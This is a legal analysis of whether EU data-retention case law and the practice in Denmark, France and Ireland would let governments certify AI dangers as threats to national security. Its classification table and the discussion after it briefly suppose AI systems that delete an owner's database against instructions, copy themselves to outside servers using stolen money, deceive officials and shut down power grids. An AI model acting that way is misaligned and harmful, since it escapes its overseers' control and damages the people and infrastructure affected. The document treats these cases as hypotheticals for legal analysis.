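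A government could use these three cases to rebut the idea that a security threat always involves an enemy. The cases cannot prove that a danger without an enemy threatens *national* security, because they interpret other rules, in which public security has a broader scope. The treaty's exception for goods, which Ireland relied on in *Campus Oil*, mentions public security but does not list national security separately. Public security there has to cover threats to the survival of the state as well as lesser dangers. The ePrivacy Directive lists the two separately, so public security there covers only threats that do not fall under national security.

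*Tsakouridis* shows why it would be misleading to apply tests from other areas of EU law directly to data retention. Organised drug dealing could meet even the demanding test for expelling a long-settled EU citizen, yet under the 2022 judgments it does not, as such, justify general retention. The border rules are even less comparable, because grounds for border checks need not involve a risk to national security. Since 2024 the Schengen Borders Code has listed large-scale public health emergencies as a possible reason for checks, along with terrorism and large international events, such as football tournaments.

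Emiliou qualified his remark about essential state functions with "may". Safeguarding national security is also only one of the essential functions covered by Article 4(2), so a danger to another, such as protecting public health, need not be a danger to national security.

The Court of Justice has not applied paragraph 135 to accidents or natural disasters. Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges member states to help one another after a terrorist attack or a "natural or man-made disaster". This could suggest that disasters are comparable to terrorism in gravity. It could also suggest that EU treaties name disasters when they are meant to cover them, and the Court did not name them in paragraph 135.

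An earthquake is the weakest candidate for the exception because it involves no human activity. A meltdown at a nuclear power station is a stronger candidate because people run the station, the state can punish them for breaking safety rules, and a bad enough release of radiation could empty a city and directly threaten the population. On the narrow reading, the meltdown would count only if someone had sabotaged the reactor.

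### Where uplift and loss of control belong

A government certifying an AI danger would have to say which event it feared, because "AI catastrophe" is not a legal category. The table classifies six possible events by their nature, regardless of how likely they are.

| Event | Does a human being intend the harm? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters use a chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners | Yes | Crime |
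| A gang uses an AI agent to lock one hospital's files for ransom | Yes | Serious crime, perhaps a serious threat to public security |
| A group uses AI to help it create and spread a deadly contagious disease | Yes | Threat to national security |
| An AI agent ignores its instructions and deletes its owner's customer database | No | None of these, unless someone broke the law |
| An AI system copies itself to outside servers and pays for them with stolen money | No | Threat to public security at most, unless it does something worse |
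| An escaped AI system shuts down a country's power grid for weeks | No | Threat to national security, unless there must be a hostile human being |

The first three events involve uplift, and their classification depends almost entirely on the attack, not the AI. A deliberate epidemic would be terrorism, or something very like it, whether or not AI helped the attackers. Uplift that only helps people commit ordinary crimes stays in the lower categories, even if it makes those crimes much more common. A government might argue that AI-assisted fraud could become so common that people stopped trusting their banks, which would damage an economic structure. After the Irish and German judgments, it would have to show a danger to the banking system itself, because a large number of victims would not be enough.

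Whether loss of control counts as a threat to national security depends much more on which reading is right. If someone releases a dangerous system on purpose, or a foreign state directs it against a neighbour's power stations, a hostile human is involved and the case meets even the narrow reading, even if the system later escapes human control. The disputed cases are those in which a developer wanted a useful product and lost control of it.

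On the middle position, these cases can count. Training and running an AI system are human activities, like running a reactor, and if they could lead to the collapse of the power supply, they are capable of destabilising a country. The state can also punish a developer who ignored safety rules. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, there may be no one to punish, but the state can still try to prevent the activity's harmful results.

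The system's own behaviour might count as the "activity", since the Court's wording does not say that only people engage in activities. An escaped system might break into computers, deceive officials and move money, as security services expect human opponents to do, which would make it more like a terrorist group than a flood. But European criminal law punishes people and companies, not software, so the phrase "prevention and punishment" fits the developer better. A court could avoid the problem by treating the developer's decision to build and run the system as the relevant activity.

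The narrow reading would also be awkward to apply. Suppose an intrusion shuts down half of Belgium's power grid, and investigators can't yet tell who or what is behind it. The government could certify a threat to national security while a foreign intelligence service was the main suspect. If investigators then traced the attack to an AI system that nobody had told to do it, the certification would lose its legal basis, even though the system was still inside the grid's computers and the power was still out.

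## How concrete and how near must the threat be?

Even if a runaway AI system is the right kind of danger, a government must show that its own country faces that danger now or in the foreseeable future. In paragraph 137 of *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice required "sufficiently solid grounds" for finding a threat, which must be "shown to be genuine and present or foreseeable". The Court has not expressed this standard of proof as a probability, and it has never applied it to the dangers of a new technology.

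### Solid grounds and concrete circumstances

Where the English text of *La Quadrature du Net e.a. c/ Premier Ministre e.a* (2020) has "sufficiently solid grounds", the French has "circonstances suffisamment concrètes", or sufficiently concrete circumstances. The French version is the authentic one because French was the language of the case. A circumstance is something that has happened or is happening, so the French wording makes it difficult to argue that a careful report on why advanced AI will one day be hard to control would be enough. The English wording alone might allow this, since an argument can be solid without referring to any event.

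In *G.D.*, the Irish murder case of 2022, the Court held that a threat to national security "presupposes that sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen". English was the authentic language of the case. The French version (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) repeats the French phrase from 2020 and adds "survenance", meaning occurrence. So the English expressions from 2020 and 2022 describe the same standard, and the circumstances must already exist when the government certifies the threat.

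A threat can be concrete even if the authorities don't know who poses it or where they are. In *G.D.* the Court held that even targeted retention does not require the authorities to know in advance where a serious crime will happen or who will be involved. It would be odd to require more knowledge of the culprits for general retention, which is most useful when nobody knows who they are. A government could therefore rely on intelligence that an unidentified group has bought the ingredients of a nerve agent, but not on the mere possibility that someone will buy them.

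Rojszczak's *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* similarly treats a "genuine and specific threat" as the condition for untargeted retention. The Justitsministeriet's *Skitse for revision af logningsreglerne mv* (2021) reproduces a scale used by Danish terrorism analysts, which shows how much threats can vary in specificity. At the second-lowest level, the threat is only "potential", and the capacity or intention to attack is limited. At the second-highest, there is capacity, intention and planning. The Court of Justice has not said which of these levels a state must prove.

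### What "foreseeable" adds to "present"

Every threat concerns future harm. If a group has explosives and plans to use them on Saturday, the threat is already present on Thursday. If "foreseeable" covered only cases like this, it would add nothing to "present". It must also cover a threat that has not yet formed, provided that the facts likely to produce it exist. Suppose sixty trained fighters are due to leave a foreign prison in March and have said they will return to Belgium. Nobody is plotting anything in January, but the Belgian government can already foresee the threat.

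In his January 2020 opinion in *La Quadrature du Net*, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona suggested a narrower test than the Court adopted, under which a state might impose general retention in the face of "an imminent threat or extraordinary risk" that warranted an official state of emergency (Court of Justice of the European Union (2020)). The Court required neither imminence nor an emergency, so a government may impose general retention while a threat is still some way off.

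It is unclear how far off the threat can be. In *G.D.* the Court described the threat as "genuine and present, or, at the very least, foreseeable", so it must at least be foreseeable. The Court went on to require concrete circumstances in either case, so it makes little difference that the comma after "present" might suggest a foreseeable threat need not be genuine.

The time limit on retention orders roughly indicates how near the threat must be. A government that orders providers to keep records for one year can hardly justify the order by a threat it expects in 2035, because providers would have deleted the records long before then. It could argue that preparations for the threat have already begun, but it would need evidence of them.

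EU law uses a similar formula when a member state wants to expel a citizen of another. Directive 2004/38 requires that the person's own conduct represent "a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, and doesn't mention foreseeable threats. It may seem strange that a state can keep the records of eleven million people because of a foreseeable threat but can't expel one person unless the threat they pose is present.

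An expulsion, however, depends on what one person has done, whereas general retention does not depend on any particular person's conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Advocate General clarifies conditions allowing freedom of movement of EU citizens*, an adviser to the Court proposed that the host state consider the gravity of the alleged crimes, the person's part in them and any grounds for excusing him. He added that the passage of many years does not by itself prove that the person is no longer a threat. General retention also requires a danger to the whole state, while a danger to a lesser interest may justify an expulsion. One similarity that matters for AI is that the expulsion directive rejects reasons of "general prevention", much as the Court rejects general and permanent risks as a reason for retention.

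### Threats that persist and risks that are permanent

In *G.D.* the Court held that the "general and permanent risk" of disturbances and serious crimes does not count as a threat to national security. But a state may renew a retention order while the threat persists, so a threat can evidently last for years and still qualify. The French court that referred *La Quadrature du Net* had described the terrorist threat as persistent.

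A useful way to tell the two apart is to ask what would end the danger. A threat from a particular armed group may end when its leaders are captured or its war ends, but nothing will end the risk of murder. This question follows from the reference in *G.D.* to "the specific nature of the circumstances" that make up a threat, though the Court did not propose the question itself.

Some dangers from AI have no obvious end. Once a developer has published a model's files, anyone can copy them and run the model without permission, and nobody can recall the copies. If the model can help make a weapon, it will still be able to do so years later. Critics of a certification could call this a permanent risk. The government could answer that the Court used that phrase about crime and disturbances, not about dangers to a country's existence. That is a fair reading, but the government would still have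 to show concrete circumstances.

A government would have a stronger case if it relied on circumstances that could change, such as a group's attempts to use an AI model or a flaw in hospital software that engineers expect to repair by the summer. The existence of capable AI is, by itself, much closer to a permanent risk.

### The same test for airline passengers

The Court applied the standard outside telecommunications in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge to Belgian law. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the authorities the booking data of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries, which computers then check against databases and risk criteria. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU, and Belgium had extended it to all of them.

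The Court held that a state may collect passenger data from all flights within the EU only if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" to believe it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. As with phone records, the measure must be temporary and open to independent review, and the threat itself can establish the link to the passengers' data. The operative part of the judgment, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in *CJEU Case C-817/19*, prohibits blanket collection without such a threat. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, likewise describes including all these flights as a measure for exceptional situations.

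Without such a threat, a state may cover only selected flights, such as those on certain routes or from certain airports, and only where there are "indications" that justify the choice. It must review its selection regularly. "Solid grounds" must therefore amount to more than indications. Three boarding passes from Malaga to Charleroi on a smuggler's phone might justify checking passengers on that route, but not everyone who flies to Belgium from Vienna, Riga or Porto.

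A government that wants a looser standard could also cite part of the judgment. For flights between the EU and the rest of the world, the Court accepted the processing of every passenger's data without any finding of a particular threat. It reasoned that excluding some passengers would defeat the purpose of identifying dangerous ones, and that the crimes concerned had an objective link with air travel. So the Court does not always require a concrete threat before the state processes data on people it has no reason to suspect. But it did require one for flights within the EU, and it has never relaxed the requirement for general retention of communications data.

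### Whether the precautionary principle could lower the standard

EU law does allow action on weaker evidence elsewhere. Under the precautionary principle, public authorities may restrict a product before scientists have proved it harmful. In the leading case, *Pfizer* (2002), the EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, because bacteria might become resistant to it and spread to people. The manufacturer argued that the EU institutions had assessed the risk wrongly and misapplied the principle. According to a summary by the UN Environment Programme, the EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, rejected all its claims.

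*Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, explains that the judges in *Pfizer* did not demand "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real. But they held that a ban cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on scientifically unverified conjecture. The authorities must first assess the probability and severity of the harm. *Pfizer* therefore requires scientific evidence of a possible mechanism, but not proof that the harm will occur.

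A government that feared AI could argue that it need not wait until a disaster was developing. Researchers could support that argument by explaining how a system might escape control and demonstrating parts of the process in a laboratory, even if no country had yet come under threat.

There are reasons to doubt that the precautionary principle carries over to surveillance. A ban on an antibiotic mostly costs the seller income, as it did Pfizer. A retention order would reduce the privacy of every phone user in the country, though hardly any of them has done anything to create the danger, and the state may restrict privacy only as far as is strictly necessary. Precaution resolves doubts about a product in favour of safety, but the Charter requires the state to justify an interference with private life, so doubts about whether the threat exists count against the state. A ban also removes the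 hazard itself, while stored phone records at best help the authorities to find someone.

The best argument for extending the principle is that an AI catastrophe may be irreversible. A state that waits too long for concrete circumstances can usually recover, since after a first terrorist attack it can still prevent a second. If the first event might kill much of the population, there may be no opportunity to learn from it. Unused records, by contrast, can be deleted. The Court has also accepted that people have rights on both sides. In 2020 it held that judges interpreting the data retention rules must take account of the rights in Articles 3 and 4 of the Charter, which protect physical integrity and forbid inhuman treatment. If the state has a duty to protect people, the argument goes, uncertainty should not always count against keeping the records.

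Precaution has sometimes extended beyond products. Ferri (2025) cites Goldner Lang's work on the precautionary principle and government limits on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those limits restricted the liberty of millions of people who were not ill. If uncertainty about a virus could justify confining people to their homes, it may seem inconsistent to say that uncertainty about AI can never justify retaining their phone records.

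However, restricting travel reduces the danger directly, because a traveller can carry a virus without knowing it. An ordinary phone call has no comparable connection with an AI disaster. The state can also take precautions that act on the source of the danger, such as testing AI systems before release or forbidding the riskiest ones. The precautionary principle seems unlikely to replace the requirement of concrete circumstances, but it could still influence how a judge treats scientific disagreement about what those circumstances mean.

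### Three statements about AI

Suppose that a government is considering a certification and receives three documents:

- **A survey.** AI researchers were asked for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the population. The median answer is 0.5 per cent.
- **A forecast.** A public research institute expects that within 12 months an AI model will be able to guide an untrained person through the making of a dangerous virus.
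- **An incident report.** Police in Liège found a toxin in a flat, with instructions that an AI model had written. The two men who made it are in custody.

| Wording | Survey | Forecast | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete circumstances have arisen | No | Only if it rests on facts, such as test results | Yes |
| Present threat | No | No | Only if others can still act |
| Foreseeable threat | No | Perhaps | Only if there are signs of a repetition |
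| More than a general and permanent risk | No | Perhaps | Yes, if it forms part of something larger |
| More than a purely hypothetical risk (*Pfizer*) | Probably not | Yes, if the science is sound | Yes |
| Threat from a person's own conduct (expulsion) | No | No | Yes, from the two men |

The survey is the weakest of the three because it contains only opinions about how likely something is, and no circumstances. If a risk of 0.5 per cent a year justified an order this year, it would justify one every year after that, so the risk is permanent almost by definition. Restating it as about 5 per cent over ten years makes the risk look larger without adding any facts.

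Survey results also depend on how one combines the answers. If nine out of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the other puts it at 5 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent but the mean is 0.59 per cent. A judge would have no legal reason to prefer either number.

The forecast is harder to classify. The threat looks foreseeable because the forecast gives a date and names a particular capability. If the institute only extended a trend line, the concrete circumstances have yet to arise, but tests showing that current models already guide untrained people through eight of the ten steps would be circumstances in the Court's sense. Such results would still show only that a capability is coming, not that anyone will use it against Belgium. On the Danish scale, they would be evidence of capacity but not of intention or planning. A government would also want other evidence,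 such as intelligence that an extremist group has been looking for this kind of help.

The incident is certainly concrete, but on its own it may be the least useful of the three. The two men are in prison, so the threat they posed has probably passed, and the police could call the incident a serious crime. It would be much stronger evidence if the men belonged to a network or had made enough toxin to poison a city's water supply. A concrete event still has to be evidence of a continuing or future threat to national security.

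A government would come closer to showing a foreseeable threat by citing the incident and the forecast together than by citing either alone. The incident shows that people are already trying to make weapons with AI, and the forecast suggests that their next attempt may be more successful. The survey adds little, though it might persuade a judge that the worry is not eccentric.

Probability estimates are therefore most useful as interpretations of facts. A terrorism analyst who says that an attack is likely this year is also giving a probability, but she bases it on known people, money and travel. An AI forecaster who could point to comparable facts would deserve to be taken just as seriously. The Court's wording does not exclude or require numerical estimates.

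The wording also does not require experts to agree. In *Pfizer*, the EU's scientific committee had advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the court allowed the institutions to depart from that advice because they gave adequate scientific reasons. Similar reasoning could apply if specialists accept the test results for an AI model but disagree about how soon criminals will exploit the model. A dispute about whether the danger exists at all would weaken the state's case more, because the state must show that the threat is genuine.

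### Why great severity is not enough

An official might object that this analysis ignores the size of the disaster. A 0.5 per cent annual chance of losing a tenth of Belgium's population, about 1.18 million people, amounts to 5,900 expected deaths a year. The bombers who attacked Brussels in March 2016 killed fewer than forty. It seems perverse that governments may certify terrorism but not something that is, on this calculation, more than a hundred times worse.

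The Court's wording does not support multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths. The Court already distinguished threats to national security from lesser dangers by their nature and seriousness. In *G.D.* it added specific circumstances and joined the three with "and". Seriousness helps to decide whether a danger would threaten national security if it arose, but concrete circumstances are needed to show that it has arisen or is about to. The multiplication merges these two questions, so a large enough number of deaths can hide the absence of such circumstances.

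Letting a state rely on expected deaths alone would also remove any practical limit on retention. The chance of nuclear war in a given year may be small, but the losses would be enormous, and the missiles are not going away. The state could then keep everyone's records for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

The official's one good reply is that the circumstances need only be "sufficiently" concrete, and what is sufficient may depend on what is at stake. A judge might accept weaker evidence of a plot to release a plague than of a plot to blow up a bridge. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this approach in 2006, in a case about police searching large numbers of people's records for potential terrorists. It accepted that a lower probability may be enough where the possible harm is greater. But it held that even a threat of the gravest harm needs a factual basis, which the general tension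 since the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not provide.

The German ruling does not bind the Court of Justice, but its approach fits well with the word "sufficiently". Under that approach, severity could help a government whose forecast is based on test results and signs of hostile interest, because the judge would have facts to weigh. Severity could not make up for the lack of such facts in a certification based on the survey.

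## What evidence have governments used to certify a threat?

The Court of Justice left it to each government to gather the facts behind a certification. Denmark publishes its facts with the order, France's became public mainly because people sued, and Ireland keeps its evidence secret. The most complete guide to what a government considers sufficient is therefore a sixteen-page Danish annex, which is mostly about who might attack Denmark and what they have done recently.

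### Denmark's order of March 2026

Denmark's *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata* (Retsinformation, order no. 397) took effect on 30 March 2026. For one year, it requires phone companies to record who called or texted whom, when, on which device and through which mast. It also requires e-mail providers to log senders' and recipients' addresses. The companies must keep each record for a year. The justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, signed the order under a 2022 law that repeats the Court's threat test almost word for word and limits such orders to a year at a time.

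Annex 1 gives the ministry's reasons. The ministry asked four bodies for information: the Director of Public Prosecutions, the police intelligence service (PET), the military intelligence service, and SAMSIK, a civil-security agency that assesses cyber threats. It quoted their answers at length and made separate findings on terrorism, espionage and cyberattack. It also relied on four public threat assessments, the oldest of which, on espionage, dates from May 2023.

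On terrorism, PET's Centre for Terror Analysis put the threat at "serious", level 4 of 5. It reported that people and groups inside and outside Denmark had the capacity and intention to attack Danish targets, and named Islamic State and al-Qaida as the main sources of the Islamist threat. It also reported that Iran was using criminals more to carry out attacks, and that Iran threatened Jewish and Israeli interests and some Iranian dissidents in Denmark. The ministry also took into account the war between Iran and both Israel and the United States, which had begun only three weeks before the minister signed.

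The prosecutor supplied figures from the police case system for 2025, when police charged five people with terrorism offences, prosecutors indicted five, and courts convicted four. These were not necessarily the same people, since a case can take years. In one case, two Swedes aged 18 and 20 took five hand grenades to a spot near the Israeli embassy in Copenhagen in the autumn of 2024. They threw two at the embassy and hit a nearby block of flats. A court sentenced them to 12 and 14 years in February 2026, and the case is under appeal. The ministry wrote that such cases supported the agencies' assessments, so it did not treat the numbers alone as proof.

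The Centre for Terror Analysis also reported some evidence against the finding. It noted that Islamists had paid less attention to Denmark over the past year than in 2023 and 2024, at least in connection with perceived insults to Islam. It added that Islamists living in Denmark were concentrating less on planning attacks and more on recruitment, and that the threat could fall if this continued. The ministry left these remarks out when it explained its finding, though it did mention that terrorists in Europe had killed fewer people in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years. The omission matters because level 4, on the scale that the ministry reproduced in 2021, involves planning as well as capacity and intention. But the centre had reported only a reduction in planning and kept the threat at level 4, so the ministry could probably have justified the same finding with the remarks included.

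The espionage finding is based mostly on the behaviour of foreign states. PET described Russia as the main danger. Russian agents had carried out sabotage in several European countries, and PET thought it very likely that the threat would grow whether the war in Ukraine froze or escalated. China was seeking technology and research, for instance through partnerships with Danish universities. Iran was targeting dissidents, and people in Denmark were giving Turkey information about residents they suspected of links to groups it opposes.

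Yet the prosecutor's figures for 2025 show no espionage charges, indictments or convictions. The ministry acknowledged this but wrote that it could not change its assessment. One explanation is that the figures normally exclude charges not yet read out in open court, and the authorities may keep a charge secret when a foreign power is involved. A competent spy may also never face charges.

The cyber finding is the hardest to judge. SAMSIK rated the threats of cyber-espionage and cybercrime "very high", that of cyberactivism "high", and that of destructive cyberattacks only "medium". Pro-Russian hackers regularly flooded Danish websites with traffic, and sometimes tried to manipulate industrial control systems. Ordinary cybercrime and brief website outages don't threaten national security in the Court's sense, so the finding has to rest on espionage and the possibility of worse attacks. Danish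 police records have no separate code for cyberattacks that count as crimes against the state. The ministry knew of no such case in 2025, but gave that no weight either.

The ministry found each of the three threats to be serious, genuine and present for the next 12 months. It then concluded that the evidence as a whole met the threat test. It did not say which of the three findings would have been enough alone.

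### How the Danish evidence has changed since 2022

Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering*, the first order under the 2022 law, and Justitsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata* (2025) have annexes with the same structure. The table gives the figures the ministry reported at the time, each for the calendar year before its order.

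| | Order of 2022 | Order of 2025 | Order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People charged, indicted and convicted for terrorism | 42, 11 and 10 | 7, 3 and 13 | 5, 5 and 4 |
| People charged, indicted and convicted for espionage | 3, 3 and 2 | 1, 1 and 5 | None |
| Terrorist threat | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Threat of destructive cyberattacks | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Finding on each of the three threats | Serious, genuine and present | Serious, genuine and present | Serious, genuine and present |

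Terrorism charges fell from 42 to five, but the ministry's finding did not change. In 2025 the ministry cited the previous year's five espionage convictions to support its finding, but a year later, when there were none, it said this made no difference. A conviction is strong evidence that spies are active, while a lack of convictions may only mean that the police have caught nobody. Still, if convictions are evidence of a threat, their absence must be at least slight evidence against one, and the ministry did not explain why it could ignore the change entirely.

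The 2022 cyber finding was the least supported by evidence of an active enemy. Denmark's cyber-security centre reported that several states could carry out a destructive cyberattack but probably did not currently intend to. It considered attempts unlikely within two years and called the danger a "potential threat". The ministry nevertheless certified "cyberattacks and cyber-espionage" together as a present threat.

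Denmark's evidence went beyond capacity. The centre rated the threat of cyber-espionage "very high", and the ministry relied on incidents and attempted attacks that the centre had recorded. But by putting the two dangers under one heading, the ministry avoided having to justify the one with weaker evidence. A government could do the same with AI by listing a speculative danger next to one with better evidence.

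### The French rulings and decrees

Some of the cases in *La Quadrature du Net* began in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which had to decide them after the Court of Justice answered its questions. The prime minister argued that the Court of Justice, in its answer, had encroached on the member states' responsibility for national security. La Quadrature du Net (2021), the digital-rights association the judgment is named after, objected that the government was in effect trying to deprive the judgment of its force.

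According to the Conseil d'État's *Données de connexion* (2021), a press release, the French judges also checked that following EU law would not compromise the requirements of the French Constitution. They then applied the threat test themselves. They had no certification to review because the French rules had simply required providers to keep everyone's data for a year, with no end date. In the Conseil d'État's *French Data Network et autres* (2021), they found a serious and genuine threat that was "not only foreseeable but also present", and based this on evidence that they had requested during the proceedings:

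- Terrorists had carried out six attacks in France in 2020, killing seven people and injuring eleven, and the authorities had already foiled two more in 2021.
- France's public alert system had been at its highest level, "attack emergency", from late October 2020 until early March 2021, and then at the level below.
- Foreign spies were interested in France's armed forces, technology and economy, and French companies faced industrial espionage, sabotage, attacks on their reputations and attempts to lure away their experts.
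- Radical and extremist groups had become more active, which the judges described as a serious threat to "public peace".

The first two items are strong evidence, but the others are more doubtful. Losing a firm's best engineer to a rival does not destabilise France, and a threat to public peace sounds much like a threat to public security, which is a lesser ground. The judges could include these items because they measured the threat against all the "fundamental interests of the Nation" in France's internal security code. That list includes major economic and scientific interests, as well as the prevention of organised crime, which the Court of Justice does not accept as a reason for general retention. It also includes preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which could be relevant to AI. The judges did not ask whether each item met the Court's definition of national security,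 though they had quoted that definition two paragraphs earlier.

Their one objection was that French law did not require regular checks on whether the threat persisted, and they gave the government six months to add that requirement. The Journal officiel's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) came one day before the deadline. It ordered providers to keep the data for a year in view of a "serious and present" threat. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022) did the same a year later. Its only statement about the threat is a line in the preamble that refers to "the serious and present threat to national security" without saying what the threat is.

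Two private citizens and the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile asked the Conseil d'État to annul the 2022 decree. They argued, among other things, that the prime minister had given inadequate reasons. The Conseil d'État (2023) dismissed the challenge on 30 June 2023. It held that the single line was enough for a measure of this general kind. It then examined the case file and described a threat much like that of 2021.

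Terrorists had carried out eight attacks since 2020, and the authorities had foiled ten plots, four of them in 2021 and three in 2022. The judges also mentioned the Syrian-Iraqi region, instability in the Sahel, terrorists who acted more independently of groups abroad, and the large number of people in France convicted of terrorism or in custody for it. The war in Ukraine had increased the risk of espionage, and far-right and far-left groups were more active. Cyberattacks were new to the list. The authorities had recently foiled attempts against financial and industrial systems, including those of companies that the state considers vital.

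If the court counted attacks the same way both times, six of the eight had happened in 2020 and only two since. As in Denmark, a decline in the most visible kind of evidence did not change the conclusion. The judges also wrote that many of the threats were particularly serious, which implies that some were not. They did not say which, and did not need to, because the terrorist threat alone could support the decree.

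### Ireland's secret evidence

Ireland introduced its current system on 26 June 2023, after the Court of Justice ruled against the old one in *G.D.* Under section 3A of the Communications (Retention of Data) Act 2011, the justice minister assesses the threat to the state and applies to a designated High Court judge for an order. According to the Department of Justice's *Minister McEntee obtains High Court order requiring the retention of data* (2023), the minister, Helen McEntee, obtained the first order at once. It required providers to keep user, traffic and location data for 12 months.

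The judge's reasons for granting the order are unknown. The Irish Times' *Court order obtained by Minister does not equate to mass surveillance* (2023) reports that the hearing lasted an hour and 40 minutes, and that the application rested on information sworn by a senior official about the minister's assessment. McEntee applied for the second order on 21 June 2024. The Law Society of Ireland's *McEntee obtains new order on data retention* (2024) reports that this hearing was also private, and that no opposing party took part.

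A third order followed on 20 June 2025. The notice in the state gazette, Iris Oifigiúil (2025), says that providers must keep all the categories of data listed in the Act's second schedule for 12 months. It does not describe the threat, even in general terms. The French decree at least shows that the prime minister considers the threat present, but the Irish notice does not say whether the threat is present or only foreseeable.

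The Irish orders therefore show that a government can certify a threat without telling the public anything about it, but not what evidence is sufficient. The file might be as detailed as the Danish annex or consist mainly of the minister's opinion.

### A checklist from the published reasons

The Danish annexes and the two French rulings let readers compare the evidence governments have relied on. The last column shows the practice so far. A court could still accept a certification that lacked something all the earlier ones contained.

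| Item | Denmark | France | Has a government managed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile people or states | Yes, many of them by name | Yes, mostly by type | No |
| Capacity to do harm | Yes | Yes, as completed attacks show | No |
| Intention to do harm | Yes, except for destructive cyberattacks in 2022 | Yes, as attacks and plots show | Only for part of a threat |
| Recent incidents | Yes, some of them abroad | Yes | No |
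| Criminal cases | Always for terrorism, not always for espionage, never for cyberattacks | People convicted or detained for terrorism, in 2023 | Yes |
| A published assessment by a security agency | Yes | No, the judges relied on the case file | Yes |
| An outlook for the next 12 months | Yes | No | Yes |

Recent incidents may be the most important evidence. Even where Denmark had no prosecutions to report, its agencies described past incidents, such as hackers' attempts to tamper with industrial equipment. This fits the Court's requirement that concrete circumstances have arisen. The incidents did not all have to happen in Denmark. PET based its warning about Russian sabotage there largely on sabotage elsewhere in Europe and on Russia's continuing efforts to gather information about Danish infrastructure. By the same reasoning, a government might rely on an AI-assisted attack in a neighbouring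 country if it could explain why its own country might be attacked next.

A government doesn't have to name a particular group. The French judges referred to Sunni Islamists and the far right without identifying any organisation, and the Danish terrorism analysts warned of attackers with no clear ties to any known group. But every threat in these documents comes from people who mean harm, and neither country has certified an accident, a disease or a technical failure. This doesn't prove that the law requires a hostile actor, because a government that can cite terrorism has no reason to test whether other threats qualify.

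The threat test accepts a threat that is only foreseeable, but the Danish ministry and the French judges described the threat as present each time. Nobody has yet had to decide how much evidence a foreseeable threat requires, so a government that certified one would be relying on a part of the test that these precedents do not illustrate.

In its published reasons, the ministry also said little about how the harm would destabilise the country. Two grenades that hit a block of flats gravely endanger the residents, but they could hardly bring down Denmark's constitutional or economic structures. The ministry did not discuss this, presumably because the Court had named terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. Espionage and sabotage by a foreign state are also familiar dangers to a state. A government certifying a danger from AI could not simply assume that the harm would destabilise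 the country, unless the danger was an act of terrorism or an attack by another state.

Finally, the Danish agencies described the likelihood of conduct by particular states and groups in words such as "likely" and "very likely". A survey of experts would seem unusual alongside this evidence.

### Whether any certification mentions AI

The Danish annexes of 2022, 2025 and 2026 do not mention AI, and neither do the French decree of 2022 or the passages in which the French judges describe the threat. The Danish ministry also relied on its agencies' separate threat reports, so anything they contain about AI would have been part of the background to its decision, but the ministry did not give AI as one of its reasons. The Irish evidence might mention AI, but the public cannot find out.

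The closest comparison is a passage in the 2026 order about quantum computers. Danish military intelligence warned that China was trying to build quantum computers that could break existing encryption. It thought China was probably already collecting other countries' encrypted data to read later.

This warning concerns a future technology, but unlike a general warning about progress in computing, it names a state with an interest in using the technology and describes something that state is probably doing now. In its own finding on espionage, the ministry relied on China's current spying and did not mention quantum computers. A warning about AI could take the same form if, for example, an intelligence service knew that a hostile group was collecting laboratory equipment while waiting for a more capable model.

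### Whether governments have set the bar too low

Critics have attacked the Irish system most fiercely. Digital Rights Ireland (2023), the campaign group that brought down the EU's retention directive in 2014, called the 2023 order a form of mass surveillance and said it was probably contrary to the Court's case law. It warned that criminal trials could collapse if they depended on unlawfully retained data. In Irish Legal News' *‘Grossly irresponsible’ surveillance regime expected to face EU court challenge*, the digital-rights expert TJ McIntyre predicted that a challenge in the European courts was "certain".

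Critics can also draw on the Danish and French documents. Terrorism, espionage and hostile hacking are likely to continue for years. If a ministry can treat a fall in prosecutions as irrelevant, it is hard to see what evidence would lead it to find that the threat had ended. General retention could then become permanent in practice through yearly renewals. The Danish justice ministry also chooses which agencies to ask, weighs their answers and issues the order, so nobody involved at that stage has the job of arguing that the threat is too weak.

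The governments have a reasonable reply. The Law Society of Ireland's *Telecoms firms must retain data for 12 months* (2023) reports that the Irish Department of Justice denied that its order amounted to mass surveillance, and pointed out that the minister had assessed the threat before applying. Secrecy also has a purpose, since a detailed account of what the security services know would help the people they are watching. The French judges added that a renewal requires only proof that a sufficient threat exists, even if it is not new or different. Falling numbers may also mean that the police are succeeding, and a government should not have to wait for more successful attacks before it can continue a measure meant to prevent them.

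This reply is convincing for terrorism, where both countries could point to real attacks and to people who wanted to carry out more. It is less convincing for the items that governments added to the terrorist threat, such as poached engineers or overloaded websites. Those items have survived because one sufficient threat justifies an order, so the judges did not need to test the rest separately. A government could add AI in the same way to a certification that already rested on terrorism, but a ruling upholding the order would not establish that AI was a sufficient threat by itself.

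## Who checks the certification, and how long can it last?

A government that adds a weak threat to a strong one, or leaves awkward remarks out of its reasons, will usually get away with it unless someone else examines the finding. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore attached two safeguards, a time limit and an independent review, to general retention in paragraphs 138 and 139 of *La Quadrature du Net and Others*. It described both briefly, and France, Ireland and Denmark have implemented them in very different ways.

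### What the two paragraphs require

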